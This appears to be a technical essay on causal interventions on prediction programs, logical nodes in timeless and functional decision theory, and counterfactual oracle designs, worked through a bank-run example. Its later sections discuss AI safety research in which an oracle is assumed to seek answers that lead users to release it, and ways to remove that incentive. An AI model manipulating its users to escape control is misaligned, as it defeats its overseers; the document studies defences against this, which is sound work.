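Sometimes a change is useful only because others know about it. Mishra and colleagues describe a game in which one of the first player's actions is worse for her than the alternative, whatever the second player does. If she openly commits to that action, the second player changes his reply and her payoff rises from 2 to 3. If she switched to it in secret, his reply would stay the same and her payoff would fall.

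### Experiments that would measure the two effects

Records of past forecasts and outcomes may not reveal either effect. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study the average outcome Y for data x when someone sets the forecast to ŷ, which they write as

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)].

They show that records of a deterministic program do not in general determine this quantity, because each x occurs with only one forecast.

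The calm and troubled weeks from the example without an auditor illustrate the difficulty. The constant in that example's equation for a run is 0.04 in calm weeks and 0.16 in troubled weeks, instead of 0.1. In calm weeks both displays show 0.2 and runs happen 20 percent of the time (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.08). In troubled weeks both show 0.8 and runs happen 80 percent of the time (0.16 + 0.32 + 0.32). In that equation most of the risk comes from the displays, but the records would look the same if depositors ignored the displays and the underlying conditions alone made runs 20 percent likely in calm weeks and 80 percent likely in troubled weeks.

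Random variation in the forecasts resolves this. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that rounding can also help, because two weeks with almost identical data may fall on either side of a rounding boundary and get clearly different forecasts. If the data themselves affect the outcome smoothly, a jump in the outcome at that boundary must come from the forecast.

To measure the effect of a register intervention, an experimenter could recruit many similar towns, leave every program in place, and set A's display to 0.5 or 0.6 by lottery. Runs would be 4 percentage points more common in the towns where it shows 0.6. MacDermott and colleagues add that the experimenter must assign the actions from outside the system, so that a predictor could not foresee them. An auditor who learned of the lottery in advance and took it into account would spoil the measurement.

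Measuring the effect of a program intervention requires using the lottery to select which program, f or h, bank A installs. The bank must then keep that program long enough for the auditor to test it. Runs would be 6 points more common with h than with f. Nobody should be able to predict the result of this lottery either, but the auditor must be free to examine the program once it is running, because the auditor's response is part of the effect.

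Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction using repeated rounds of a game. A change to a rule applies in every round, so others can learn about it and adapt, while a change to an ordinary variable applies to a single round after everyone has finished learning.

Both experiments would need many towns. With a 5 percent risk of a false positive and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, distinguishing a 60 percent chance of a run from a 64 percent chance takes about 2,300 towns per group. Distinguishing 64 percent from 66 percent, the difference between the register effect and the program effect, takes about 8,900 per group.

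*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that is close to a register experiment. For each applicant, the researchers randomized which of two models' scores the admissions reader saw. The randomization chose between models, but it changed only the score on the reader's screen. To learn what would happen if a college adopted one of the models outright, researchers would have to leave it in place long enough for applicants and readers to adjust.

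*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that the design of an experiment can change how readily decision-makers, such as judges, follow a prediction, and so distort the estimated effect. If depositors knew that some displays came from a lottery, they would probably pay less attention to all of them.

Even a perfect register experiment does not show what effect a new program will have. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues propose calculating that effect before deployment, by taking the program's forecast for x and working out what happens when someone sets that forecast. They explicitly assume that, given the data and the forecast, the outcome does not depend on which program produced the forecast. The assumption fails here because of the auditor. Setting A's display to 0.6 gives a 0.64 chance of a run, but installing h gives 0.66. To test whether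 the program directly affects the auditor's rule, Kenton and colleagues' method would be to change only the program, hold all the other variables fixed, and see whether the rule changes.

### How much one node should contain

So far, the value of M has been A's whole function from data to forecasts. A modeler could instead use a node for the program's answer to this week's data alone. The node could also represent the program's weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network that determine all its answers.

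The choice of program matters because programs that give the same answer this week can have different effects. The program h gives higher forecasts on every input, but a developer could instead add a line of code that returns 0.6 on this week's data and changes nothing else. The auditor, who tests the program on past weeks, would not notice this change.

| Change to A's program | A's display | Auditor's number | Chance of a run |
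|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 higher on this week's data only | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.1 higher on this week's data and half the test weeks | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 higher on every input | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 higher on the test weeks only | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.62 |

A node for this week's answer has the same value, 0.6, in three of these rows, although the chance of a run differs. A similar choice arises in functional decision theory, which holds that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure. MacDermott and colleagues note that in the original theory the agent selected only the answer to its current observation. For simplicity, they treat the agent as selecting the whole rule.

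Including nodes for both the function f that the program computes and its correct answer on x in one graph would cause trouble, because f already determines that answer. Kenton and colleagues advise modelers to choose logically independent variables, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. If f(x) = 0.5, a program that computes f cannot have 0.6 as its correct answer on x, although a malfunctioning display could still show 0.6.

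Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, let the value of a mechanism node be a set of parameters, which they consider more natural for AI agents that run on neural networks. A network's weights give a finer description than the function it computes, because different weights can compute the same function. For example, swapping two units in the same hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but none of the answers. An auditor who only runs the program would publish the same number either way, but one who inspects the weights might react to the difference. Training works by adjusting weights, and a single adjustment usually changes the answers to many inputs at once.

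Jørgensen and colleagues rely on the theory of causal abstraction, which specifies when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. For the banks, that depends on whether all the programs that share a value of the node have the same effects. A node for the program's average forecast on the test weeks would be enough to predict the auditor's number, but not A's display. A node for the whole function is enough to predict both, and a modeler needs more detail only if someone reacts to how the program computes its answers. In every version, the node describes the program in A's machine, and B's machine still computes f.

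## Changing the function everywhere: the logical node of timeless decision theory

A program intervention at bank A affects only A's machine. To change both displays at once, the modeler needs a variable upstream of both machines. One candidate is the number that f returns on this week's data, wherever anyone computes it. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) proposes nodes of this kind to handle Newcomb's problem and prisoner's dilemmas between copies. A logical node stands for the output of an abstract computation, and every physical copy of that computation is downstream of it.

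### Two calculators

Yudkowsky's argument for the extra node starts with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, each set to multiply 678 by 987. They will show their results at the same moment, so no signal can pass between them. An observer has inspected both down to the transistors and trusts them. She has not done the multiplication, but a reliable source has told her that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168. She gives each screen a 50 percent chance of showing the first number. But she would not pay ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if the calculator in Mongolia shows the first number and the one on Neptune shows the second.

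An ordinary causal graph cannot represent her beliefs. In such a graph, the screens agree because of common physical causes, such as the factory that made both calculators. Once she knows the complete physical state of each machine, those causes add nothing, so the screens should be independent and the mismatch in the bet should have a probability of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That reasoning works for dice in sealed envelopes, but here she is uncertain about the product of 678 and 987, and she can know the state of every transistor without knowing the product. Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product, with an arrow to each screen.

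He uses the node to represent the observer's uncertainty, which follows the same rules of dependence and independence as uncertainty about a physical common cause. He does not claim that numbers exist somewhere and physically affect the screens. An observer who knew every logical consequence of her own beliefs would not need the node.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes an algorithm, such as "multiply by 987", from a computation. A computation is an algorithm with all its inputs filled in, so it has exactly one output. At the banks, f is the algorithm and f(x) is the computation for this week's data.

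### Three places to cut

Salamon's *Decision theory* (2009) compares three variables that an agent could treat as its choice: its action, its "innards" (the physical circuitry between its senses and its actions), and the output of the algorithm that the circuitry runs. For a predictor, these correspond to register, program and logical interventions.

In Newcomb's problem, setting the agent's innards and setting the algorithm's output both favor taking one box. They differ when another agent runs the same algorithm and neither agent has examined the other. Setting one agent's innards then doesn't affect the other agent, while setting the algorithm's output changes what both do.

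In the bank example, the logical intervention replaces f(x) = 0.5 with f(x) = 0.6 and leaves both displays connected to f. Both now show 0.6, although A's display has no effect on B's. The chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.58. Raising f's output by 0.1 therefore adds 0.08 to the chance of a run, twice the effect of changing A's display alone.

The difference between an algorithm and a computation matters once the auditor publishes an average over past weeks. With f unchanged, the chance of a run in that example was 0.60. If f returns 0.1 more on this week's data only, the chance is 0.68. If it returns 0.1 more on every input, the auditor's average rises too, and the chance is 0.70.

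### The twin prisoner's dilemma

MacDermott and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between twins in which the player knows that her source code and her opponent's will compile into the same policy. She can find out what that policy does only by making her decision.

A node for her policy can be read in two ways. On the physical reading, the source code is a common cause of her policy and her twin's, so setting her policy removes the arrow from the code to her policy and leaves her twin's policy unchanged. On the logical reading, setting the node changes how the code compiles everywhere, so there is an arrow from her policy to her twin's.

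The payoffs in Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) show how the two readings recommend different choices. Mutual cooperation pays each player 2, mutual defection pays each 1, and a lone defector gets 3 while the other player gets 0. On the physical reading, the twin cooperates with some fixed probability p. Cooperating is then worth 2p and defecting 2p + 1, so defecting is better whatever p is. On the logical reading, the twin always matches her, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.

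MacDermott and colleagues point out that choosing a whole policy does not remove the disagreement. A causal decision theorist who selects policies instead of single acts will take one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, but she will still defect against her twin because her policy does not physically affect her twin's.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) turns the logical reading into a general rule that agents should choose as if setting the output of their own decision function. In its terms, two physical systems "subjunctively depend" on a function when both compute it. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes this as treating all implementations of a function as having identical results, even in counterfactual cases. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect has a twin of the agent in mind, so the rule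 favors taking one box.

However, functional decision theorists do not preserve every correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Choosing to smoke is evidence of the lesion, but the cancer does not depend on a prediction of that choice. A functional decision theorist therefore holds the risk of cancer fixed and smokes.

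The same distinction appears in the example of the calm and troubled weeks, where a technician who forced 0.8 onto A's display put the chance of a run at 0.62, and a visitor who saw 0.8 there put it at 0.80. Someone who does not know what kind of week it is could instead suppose that f returns 0.8 on this week's data. Both displays then change but the constant keeps its average of 0.1, so the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.74. Of the 0.18 by which the visitor's estimate exceeds the technician's, this keeps the 0.12 that came from inferring B's display and drops the 0.06 that came from inferring a troubled week.

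### Supposing that f(x) is something else

All of this assumes that "suppose f(x) = 0.6" makes sense. The main objection has three premises.

1. The function f and the input x are both fixed, so f(x) = 0.5 is a truth of arithmetic.
2. Supposing that f(x) = 0.6, while keeping the rest of arithmetic, is therefore supposing a contradiction.
3. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction.

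If the premises hold, the supposition supports 0.58 no better than any other number. Together, f(x) = 0.5 and f(x) = 0.6 imply that 0.5 = 0.6, and therefore that 0 = 0.1. Multiplying both sides by 5.8 gives 0 = 0.58, so the chance of a run is both 0.58 and 0.

A register intervention does not have this problem, because a loose cable can make the display show 0.6 while f(x) remains 0.5. No fault can change f(x) itself to 0.6, since a machine that returns 0.6 on x has failed to compute f.

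Philosophers call reasoning from an impossible supposition counterpossible reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of it exists, and they consider this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. But they note that mathematicians reason comfortably about unproved conjectures, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. They add that an agent needs only a narrow kind of counterpossible reasoning, about how other people's predictions would differ if its own output were different.

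They add that causal decision theorists are in a similar position, since a deterministic agent can perform only one physical act, and to imagine it performing another is also to imagine something impossible. The parallel is only partial, because a world in which a small miracle changes the act is logically consistent even though it breaks a law of nature, whereas no consistent world has f(x) = 0.6.

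Yudkowsky's own answer is that an agent that is still deliberating does not know its own output, so it does not know which of the worlds it imagines are impossible. Similarly, before anyone had proved Fermat's Last Theorem, people could reason coherently about what would follow if it were false. Yudkowsky's rule is to exclude only the worlds one already knows are impossible. A causal decision theorist facing her twin breaks this rule, because she imagines the two of them acting differently, which she already knows cannot happen.

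This helps a depositor who has the program and the data but has not run the program on the data. It does not help a researcher who has read 0.5 on the display and asks what would have followed from 0.6, because she already knows the output was not 0.6.

She could instead suppose, without contradiction, that the vendor had sent both banks a different program, g, which does return 0.6 on x. Setting the vendor's file to g is an ordinary causal intervention, and it gives the same 0.58.

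Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this idea in which an agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function, but they reject it as a general solution. A predictor who has worked out what the agent will do did not get the answer from a file they share, so replacing the agent's function does not automatically change the prediction. To keep the prediction accurate, one has to suppose that every predictor of the old function predicts as if that function behaved like the new one, which brings back the original question.

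*Embedded Agency* (2019) traces part of the difficulty to point of view. Someone outside a decision problem has defined it as a function of the agent and can plug in a different agent, but the agent inside cannot observe that function. A researcher studying the banks is outside, so she can usually replace the file they share. The two suppositions have different effects if the banks share no file. If B bought its program from another firm, whose engineers arrived at f independently, replacing the file from A's vendor raises the chance of a run by 0.04, while the logical intervention still raises it by 0.08.

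### Graphs and proofs

Yudkowsky and Soares would like an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the probabilities that would hold if it were true. For example, it would give the probability that the Riemann hypothesis would be true if the twin prime conjecture were false. They do not know how to define such an operator, so they assume they are given a graph showing how each logical variable affects the others, and they apply Pearl's do-operator to that graph.

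The intervention creates no contradiction inside the graph, since it deletes the equation that made f(x) equal 0.5 and nothing else in the graph implies that value. But this works only because the graph leaves out most of arithmetic. Suppose f averages two component models, which return 0.3 and 0.7 this week, and a third bank displays the first component's answer. If we set f(x) to 0.6 by cutting the arrows into it, the third bank still shows 0.3, but then 0.3 and 0.7 would have to average 0.6. Keeping the averaging rule means changing at least one component's answer, and the rule doesn't determine which, so it doesn't determine what the third bank would show.

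Soares and Fallenstein raise this problem in general form. They ask which laws of logic a deterministic algorithm would break if it returned a different output, and what would then happen to other algorithms. They doubt that these questions are meaningful.

Soares and Fallenstein also tried a second method, which doesn't use a graph. It takes a complete description of the environment, written as a program, and a description of the agent's algorithm. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome and each policy, it checks whether standard arithmetic proves that "if the algorithm selects this policy, this outcome results", and it returns the first policy for which such a proof exists. Nobody has to locate the copies of the algorithm by hand, because any valid proof takes them into account. No computer could carry out the check in every case, but they meant the method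 to define the best policy.

The method fails on very simple algorithms. In their example, selecting High, Medium or Low would lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm always selects Low. Arithmetic proves that it never selects Medium. A conditional whose first half is false counts as true, so arithmetic also proves "if it selects Medium, the outcome is worth 3". The method may then pick Medium as the best policy. Similarly, because f(x) = 0.5 is provable, both "if f returns 0.6 on x, there will be no run" and "if f returns 0.6 on x, there will certainly be a run" are provable.

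An agent that uses the method to make its own choices avoids this particular error. If it selected a policy that arithmetic proves it never selects, arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. This protects only an agent evaluating itself, not a researcher evaluating f.

It also depends on the order of the search. Suppose an agent acts on the first proof it finds about any option. If it finds a proof that returning 0.6 leads to disaster, and so returns 0.5, the conditional is true simply because the agent never returns 0.6. Nothing that happens afterwards can show that 0.6 was safe.

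Even valid proofs can lead to odd results. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game in which a human and an agent each write down a number from 0 to 10, and each receives the number of dollars they wrote if the two numbers add up to 10 or less. The human knows that the agent can predict her, so she writes 9. The agent proves that she will write 9, so it writes 1.

### No experiment for logical effects

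A lottery among towns, as described in the earlier sections, could measure the effect of a register or program intervention. But MacDermott and colleagues admit that nobody can say, even in principle, how to find the effects of a logical intervention by observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

If an experimenter installed a new program at both banks in randomly chosen towns, runs would be 8 percentage points more common there. This experiment measures the effect of physically changing two machines, and its result would be the same even if the two banks' original programs were unrelated. It therefore cannot show whether B's answer would have been different if A's had been different.

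Yudkowsky says the disputes between evidential, causal and timeless decision theory are untestable for a similar reason, since they concern decisions nobody made. He imagines a causal decision theorist proposing a test in which an outside force, unknown to the predictor, presses the button for one box. The box would be empty, as she expected. A timeless decision theorist would reply that she should choose one box herself and see what happens. Her test is a register intervention, so it breaks the connection the dispute is about.

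The modeler can still test some of what she needs to know. She can run both banks' programs on thousands of past inputs to check that they agree, and she can set each display at random to measure how much it affects depositors. If both programs compute f and each display has an effect of 0.04, the effects add up to 0.08. But she cannot determine by experiment how large the effect is when B's machine shares only part of f.

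MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a version of evidential decision theory may be an adequate substitute. This version conditions on the agent's policy and ignores the current observation, so it needs only records of which policies went with which outcomes. In their view, it differs from functional decision theory only in cases that philosophers consider poorly defined, such as the smoking lesion. In the bank example, this would mean comparing towns whose banks use different programs. If banks in riskier towns tended to buy more pessimistic programs, the comparison would mix the effect of the program with the effect of the town.

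### Which machines compute the same function

A logical intervention changes every machine that computes f, so we have to identify those machines to work out its effect on the two banks. Soares and Fallenstein ask how anyone would recognize the agent's algorithm in an opponent whose code is obfuscated or written in another language.

The simplest case is an exact copy at bank B, which gives 0.08. Yudkowsky extends this to programs that work differently but provably return the same answers. For example, Gauss is said to have used a shortcut as a schoolboy to see at once that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. His shortcut and the long addition share one logical node. Programs can share a node even if they display the answer differently. If B's screen showed the chance of no run, the modeler could set it to 1 − f(x).

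A retrained model is a harder case. Suppose B's program has the same architecture and training data as A's but started from different random weights, and returns 0.49 this week. Strictly, it computes a different function, so supposing that f(x) = 0.6 does not change B's display and adds only 0.04. Yet anyone who sees A's forecast can predict B's almost exactly. Much of that agreement comes from the data, just as two thermometers agree because they are in the same room. Whether B's forecast should change depends on why f returned 0.6. The retrained model would also return about 0.6 if the training method tends to produce 0.6 on data like these, but not if the result was an accident of A's random weights. Supposing only that f(x) = 0.6 does not specify which reason applies.

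The third case is a rough simulation. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. In the bank example, suppose B similarly runs a rough imitation of f that reproduces f's answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise shows 0.5. In Yudkowsky's approach, an arrow with a probability attached runs from the logical node to the imitation. Raising f(x) by 0.1 then raises B's expected forecast by 0.08, and the chance of a run goes up by 0.04 + 0.032 = 0.072.

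He justifies the arrow's direction by noting that a predictor would change its simulation if the original computation changed, but not the other way around. He calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc" and thinks such networks are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. The justification also assumes that someone keeps the simulation up to date. If B's imitation of A dates from last month and nobody will refit it, changing A's program would not change the imitation.

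Finally, suppose B has no machine, and its manager writes up her own guess at what A will show. She has read A's forecasts for years. If we suppose that f's answer changes for this week alone, her guess stays at 0.5 and the effect is 0.04. If we suppose that f has always returned 0.1 more on every input, she has seen higher forecasts all along and would now guess 0.6, so the effect is 0.08. She never computes f. Her guess depends, through ordinary causation, on the displays she saw in the past. Supposing that the whole function is different changes those past displays, whereas installing a new program today would not.

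MacAskill (2019), in *A critique of functional decision theory*, argues that the theory is deeply indeterminate, and cases like these support him. A commenter on Salamon's post questions the shared node itself, arguing that two similar computations should be compared directly, just as nobody needs a third, ideal plant to explain why two plants look alike. He adds that it may be impossible to find out whether two programs always give the same answers. Exact copies of software avoid most of these doubts. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can duplicate an AI system's source code or weights, which is much harder with a person.

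### Objections to the decision theory

MacAskill's other main objection is that functional decision theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will yield should take the better one. One of Yudkowsky and Soares's own examples shows this violation.

A blackmailer has a program that will publish a damaging secret, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim pays $1,000. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she wrongly predicts this for 0.09 percent of people who would refuse. A functional decision theorist refuses even after the demand arrives, because people who would refuse lose only $900 on average, while those who would pay lose $1,000. If the blackmailer's error rate were above 0.1 percent, the same reasoning would favor paying.

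The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. He then published his report as *On Functional Decision Theory* to explain why the theory has had trouble gaining acceptance among academic philosophers and why he thinks it is wrong. According to *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, Schwarz calls recommendations to accept a loss for the sake of other possible versions of oneself "insane".

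Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people who would refuse are rarely blackmailed, and that a decision theory should be judged by how well its followers do in fair problems. A problem is fair, roughly, if the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how she reasons. They admit that this is hard to make precise. A game that punishes anyone who acts as a functional decision theorist would seems unfair to such theorists, even though its outcome depends only on actions. A defender commenting on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a critical essay, adds that for any theory one can invent a world that rewards people for rejecting it. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* presents the debate as stuck and proposes treating the theory as advice about what to commit to.

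None of this settles whether a modeler may use logical nodes. Yudkowsky stresses that people can use his diagrams to calculate probabilities without adopting his decision rule. A causal decision theorist can agree that both calculators will show the same product, and a researcher can calculate 0.58 for the banks without taking a position on blackmail.

### Intervening only where the graph allows it

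A more cautious proposal from the same debate is to intervene on a node only if the modeler built the graph assuming that someone could intervene there. The test is whether each missing arrow reflects actual independence. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a graph fails this test if it gives each player's decision its own node, with no arrow between them and no common parent, because it allows the twins to choose differently. Applying the do-operator reveals this error in the graph but doesn't cause it.

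Defenders of logical nodes accept most of this. They reply that the hard part is deciding which graph to draw, and that a graph with only physical causes omits the connection between two machines that compute the same thing.

For the banks, the modeler could draw one node for f(x) with an arrow to each display, then set that node. If the graph instead has separate nodes for the two programs, with the vendor's file above them, she can set either program or the file. She should not set A's program and also change B's display on the grounds that the programs are "really" the same function, because that graph has no directed path from A's program to B's display. If she cannot say whether B's retrained model belongs under the node for f(x), she has no basis yet for choosing between 0.04 and 0.08.

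## Which reading makes a no-influence predictor coherent

A no-influence predictor aims to predict the outcome in a world where its forecast has no effect. This target is coherent only if it meets two conditions. First, the no-influence world must be well defined, meaning that the supposition behind it contains no contradiction and gives the outcome a single probability. Second, the forecast must have no effect in that world. If f returns q on this week's data, the chance of a run in the no-influence world should not depend on q.

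*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which sets out the research plan behind Bengio and colleagues' predictor, focuses on the first demand. It suggests asking how likely an event is, assuming someone deletes the AI's answer immediately. The assumption can be false, but it must be consistent. If the condition is impossible, the conditional probability is 0/0, which is undefined, so any answer satisfies the training objective and the predictor could output any of them.

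Consistency is not enough to meet the second demand. "The display at A is blank" is consistent, but the display at B may still show the same forecast.

A coherent target also doesn't guarantee that the predictor is indifferent to the real world. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Hudson and Treutlein, 2023) compares such a predictor to a person whose friends ask who would win a fight between Harry Potter and Superman. The person knows the fight is fictional but may still pick an answer to impress the friends.

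### Designs that hide the answer

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle maximizes reward and that at least one answer would lead its users to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. They design a "counterfactual oracle" so that giving such an answer no longer earns it that reward.

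Someone asks the oracle for the value of a quantity F, such as a company's profit. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule S. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward for an answer o is therefore

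I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers count, and nobody reads those, so o cannot affect F. This restores the usual guarantee for proper scoring rules, and the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. The random erasures are just a device for obtaining answers to score. The target itself is the outcome when the output register is blank.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested this on 26 fictional companies, using a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. If nobody reads the forecast, company i makes a baseline profit of 26 − i. If people read it, the company makes 70 percent of its baseline plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company with a baseline of 6 therefore makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if people read a forecast of 6.

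The network learned only from erased forecasts. Its error on those went to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not, because under the experiment's rules, publishing a perfect baseline forecast b leads to a profit of 1.3b. The resulting squared error averages about 19 over the 26 companies. To be correct after publication, a forecast would have to be 1.75 times the baseline, or 10.5 for the company above.

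The null output needs an exact definition because the company makes 6 if there is no forecast but 4.2 if the published forecast is 0. At the banks, the two cases have the same result because depositors treat a blank display as 0.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the counterfactual oracle as a twin network, a graph with two versions of the world that share the same background conditions. People read the answer in the actual version, where it affects the state of the world, but nobody reads it in the counterfactual version. The reward depends on the answer and the counterfactual state, and no arrow runs from the actual state to the reward, which removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

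A twin network for the two banks has a second display at each bank and a second bank run. The second display at A is blank. If the graph has a single node for A's answer, no path leads from it to the second run. But the second display at B still shows f(x), which is also A's answer. Once the modeler adds a node for f, a path runs from f through B's second display to the second run. Everitt and colleagues' diagram has no such path because it contains only one system that answers.

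The system in Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) needs no erasures in the real world. It learns from its records how the world works, then builds a separate "planning world" in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would score best there and displays that answer in the real world. Because the records contain no blank screens, Holtman suggests using occasions when the screen showed the answer to an unrelated question, which reveals as little about the current question as a blank screen does.

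### Three answers for the two banks

All of these designs put the null output in a register and do not change the computation. Suppose banks A and B both install a no-influence predictor. As before, the chance of a run is 0.1 + 0.4 × (forecast at A) + 0.4 × (forecast at B), and both machines run the same program f. The number q that f should return depends on what is blank in the no-influence world.

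If f returns a blank wherever anyone runs it, neither display shows a number and the chance of a run is 0.1.

If each instance blanks only its own display, then in the no-influence world for A, the display at A is blank and the display at B shows q. The chance of a run in that world is 0.1 + 0.4q. The forecast is correct only if q = 0.1 + 0.4q, so q = 1/6. The calculation for B is the same.

If neither display is blank, the answer is the self-consistent forecast, 0.5.

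| What is blank | Forecast | Actual chance of a run once both banks show it |
|---|---|---|
| f, everywhere | 0.1 | 0.18 |
| Each instance's own display | 1/6 | about 0.23 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An earlier example gave 0.3 for a blank display at A, because it held B's display at 0.5. But if f returned 0.3, B would show 0.3 too, and with A blank the chance of a run would be 0.22. Correcting the forecast to 0.22 lowers the chance to 0.188, and further corrections bring both toward 1/6.

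Blanking only one display therefore makes the target a fixed point again, which brings back the problems of fixed points. Suppose two health agencies run the same program to forecast the probability of many cases, and the government imposes social distancing if either publishes a forecast above one half. In each agency's no-influence world, only that agency's forecast is blanked. If the program returns a number above one half, the other agency's forecast triggers distancing and the true probability of many cases is 0. Otherwise, the true probability is 1. The no-influence world is well defined for any given program, but no program can forecast it correctly.

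Armstrong and O'Rourke anticipated this problem and warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to, its best answer is the value of F given that its own answer is erased, but the users want the value given that both answers are erased. At the banks, these values are 1/6 and 0.1.

Hudson and Treutlein describe a version in which OpenAI and DeepMind each have an oracle that forecasts semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that people will see the other's forecast but not its own, so each keeps adjusting to the other until both reach a fixed point. Hudson and Treutlein add that in a large group of such oracles, hiding one answer makes almost no difference.

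The bank example can show how quickly this happens. Suppose n banks run f, and each display contributes 0.8/n times its forecast to the chance of a run. If each instance blanks only its own display, the forecast must satisfy

q = 0.1 + 0.8q × (n − 1)/n.

With one bank, q is 0.1. It rises to 1/6 with two banks, about 0.36 with ten, and about 0.48 with a hundred, which is close to the 0.5 that the banks would announce if they blanked nothing.

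### Four ways to remove the forecast

Hiding an answer is one way to define a world without it. Hudson and Treutlein compare four ways, which change different nodes of the graph.

The first hides the answer by changing one output register. Besides the problem of copies, its weakness is that people who see a blank screen still want the answer, so they may rephrase the question and ask again.

On the second reading, we suppose that the predictor does not exist. In the bank example, this changes the program node at A, because the machine there now has no program. People in that world have a reason to build or buy a replacement. If bank A orders another copy of f from the same vendor, both displays show q again and the answer is 0.5. Hudson and Treutlein describe how a predictor could reach this result. When users ask it an important question, it infers that people want to ask an oracle that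 question. Since it does not exist in the world it is forecasting, it expects them to build another oracle, which reasons in the same way.

Even without a replacement, the answer depends on the input to bank B's machine. If that input is unchanged, the machine still returns q and the answer at A is 1/6. If the input includes the fact that A has no predictor, the machine blanks its own display, forecasts 0.1 and shows that number. The answer at A is then 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.14.

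Under the third null, nobody can build such a predictor. This removes f everywhere and changes the rules that determine what people can build. Hudson and Treutlein consider a null of this kind necessary to rule out fixed points that arise through other oracles, but they see two problems. First, it is unclear where to draw the line, since people and ordinary software also make forecasts that come true because others believe them, as in asset bubbles. Second, the world without oracles may be too different from ours. They think forecasts about a world with no AI systems could still yield useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

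A less drastic supposition is that such predictors exist but nobody can ever read their outputs. People then have no reason to build another one, and the rest of the world can stay much as it is, though the modeler still has to decide which systems count as such predictors.

The fourth null replaces the predictor with a simpler one that returns fixed probabilities. People still have a predictor, so its absence doesn't lead them to build a new one. The regress also stops, because the replacement does not reason about other predictors. But the answer depends on which replacement someone chooses. If a program that always returns 0.2 replaces f at both banks, the answer is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.26. If it replaces f at bank A only, the answer must satisfy q = 0.1 + 0.08 + 0.4q, which gives 0.3. Hudson and Treutlein warn that it would be risky to let the predictor influence which replacement people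 use.

| Null | What changes | Answer at bank A |
|---|---|---|
| Answer hidden | A's output register | 1/6 |
| Predictor absent | A's program | 1/6 or 0.14, or 0.5 if A buys another copy |
| No such predictor possible | f everywhere, and what people can build | 0.1, if depositors otherwise behave as they do now |
| Replacement that always returns 0.2 | A's program, or f everywhere | 0.3 or 0.26 |

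### When blanking one register is enough

Blanking one register gives the same result as blanking the function whenever every directed path from the function to the outcome runs through that register.

The three-step derivation uses ∅ for the blank and Y for the outcome. Y(R = ∅) is the outcome after someone blanks the register R, and Y(f = ∅) is the outcome if f returns a blank wherever anyone runs it.

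1. If f returns a blank and the machine works, the register is blank too.
2. Setting the register to a value it already has changes nothing. This is the composition rule for causal models, which *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) also uses in its proofs. So Y(f = ∅) = Y(f = ∅, R = ∅).
3. While someone holds the register blank, f can affect the outcome only along a path that avoids the register. By assumption there is none, so Y(f = ∅, R = ∅) = Y(R = ∅).

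Together, these steps imply that Y(f = ∅) = Y(R = ∅) for every setting of the background conditions, so the outcome has the same probability distribution under both interventions.

The same proof works for a list of registers. If every path from f to the outcome runs through at least one register on the list, blanking all the listed registers has the same effect as blanking f. The condition is not necessary, because the effects of two paths that avoid the list could cancel out.

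If the condition holds, this result lets a modeler blank the registers instead of supposing that f returns a blank, which runs into the contradiction problem of logical interventions. Whether the condition holds depends on where else the forecast can go.

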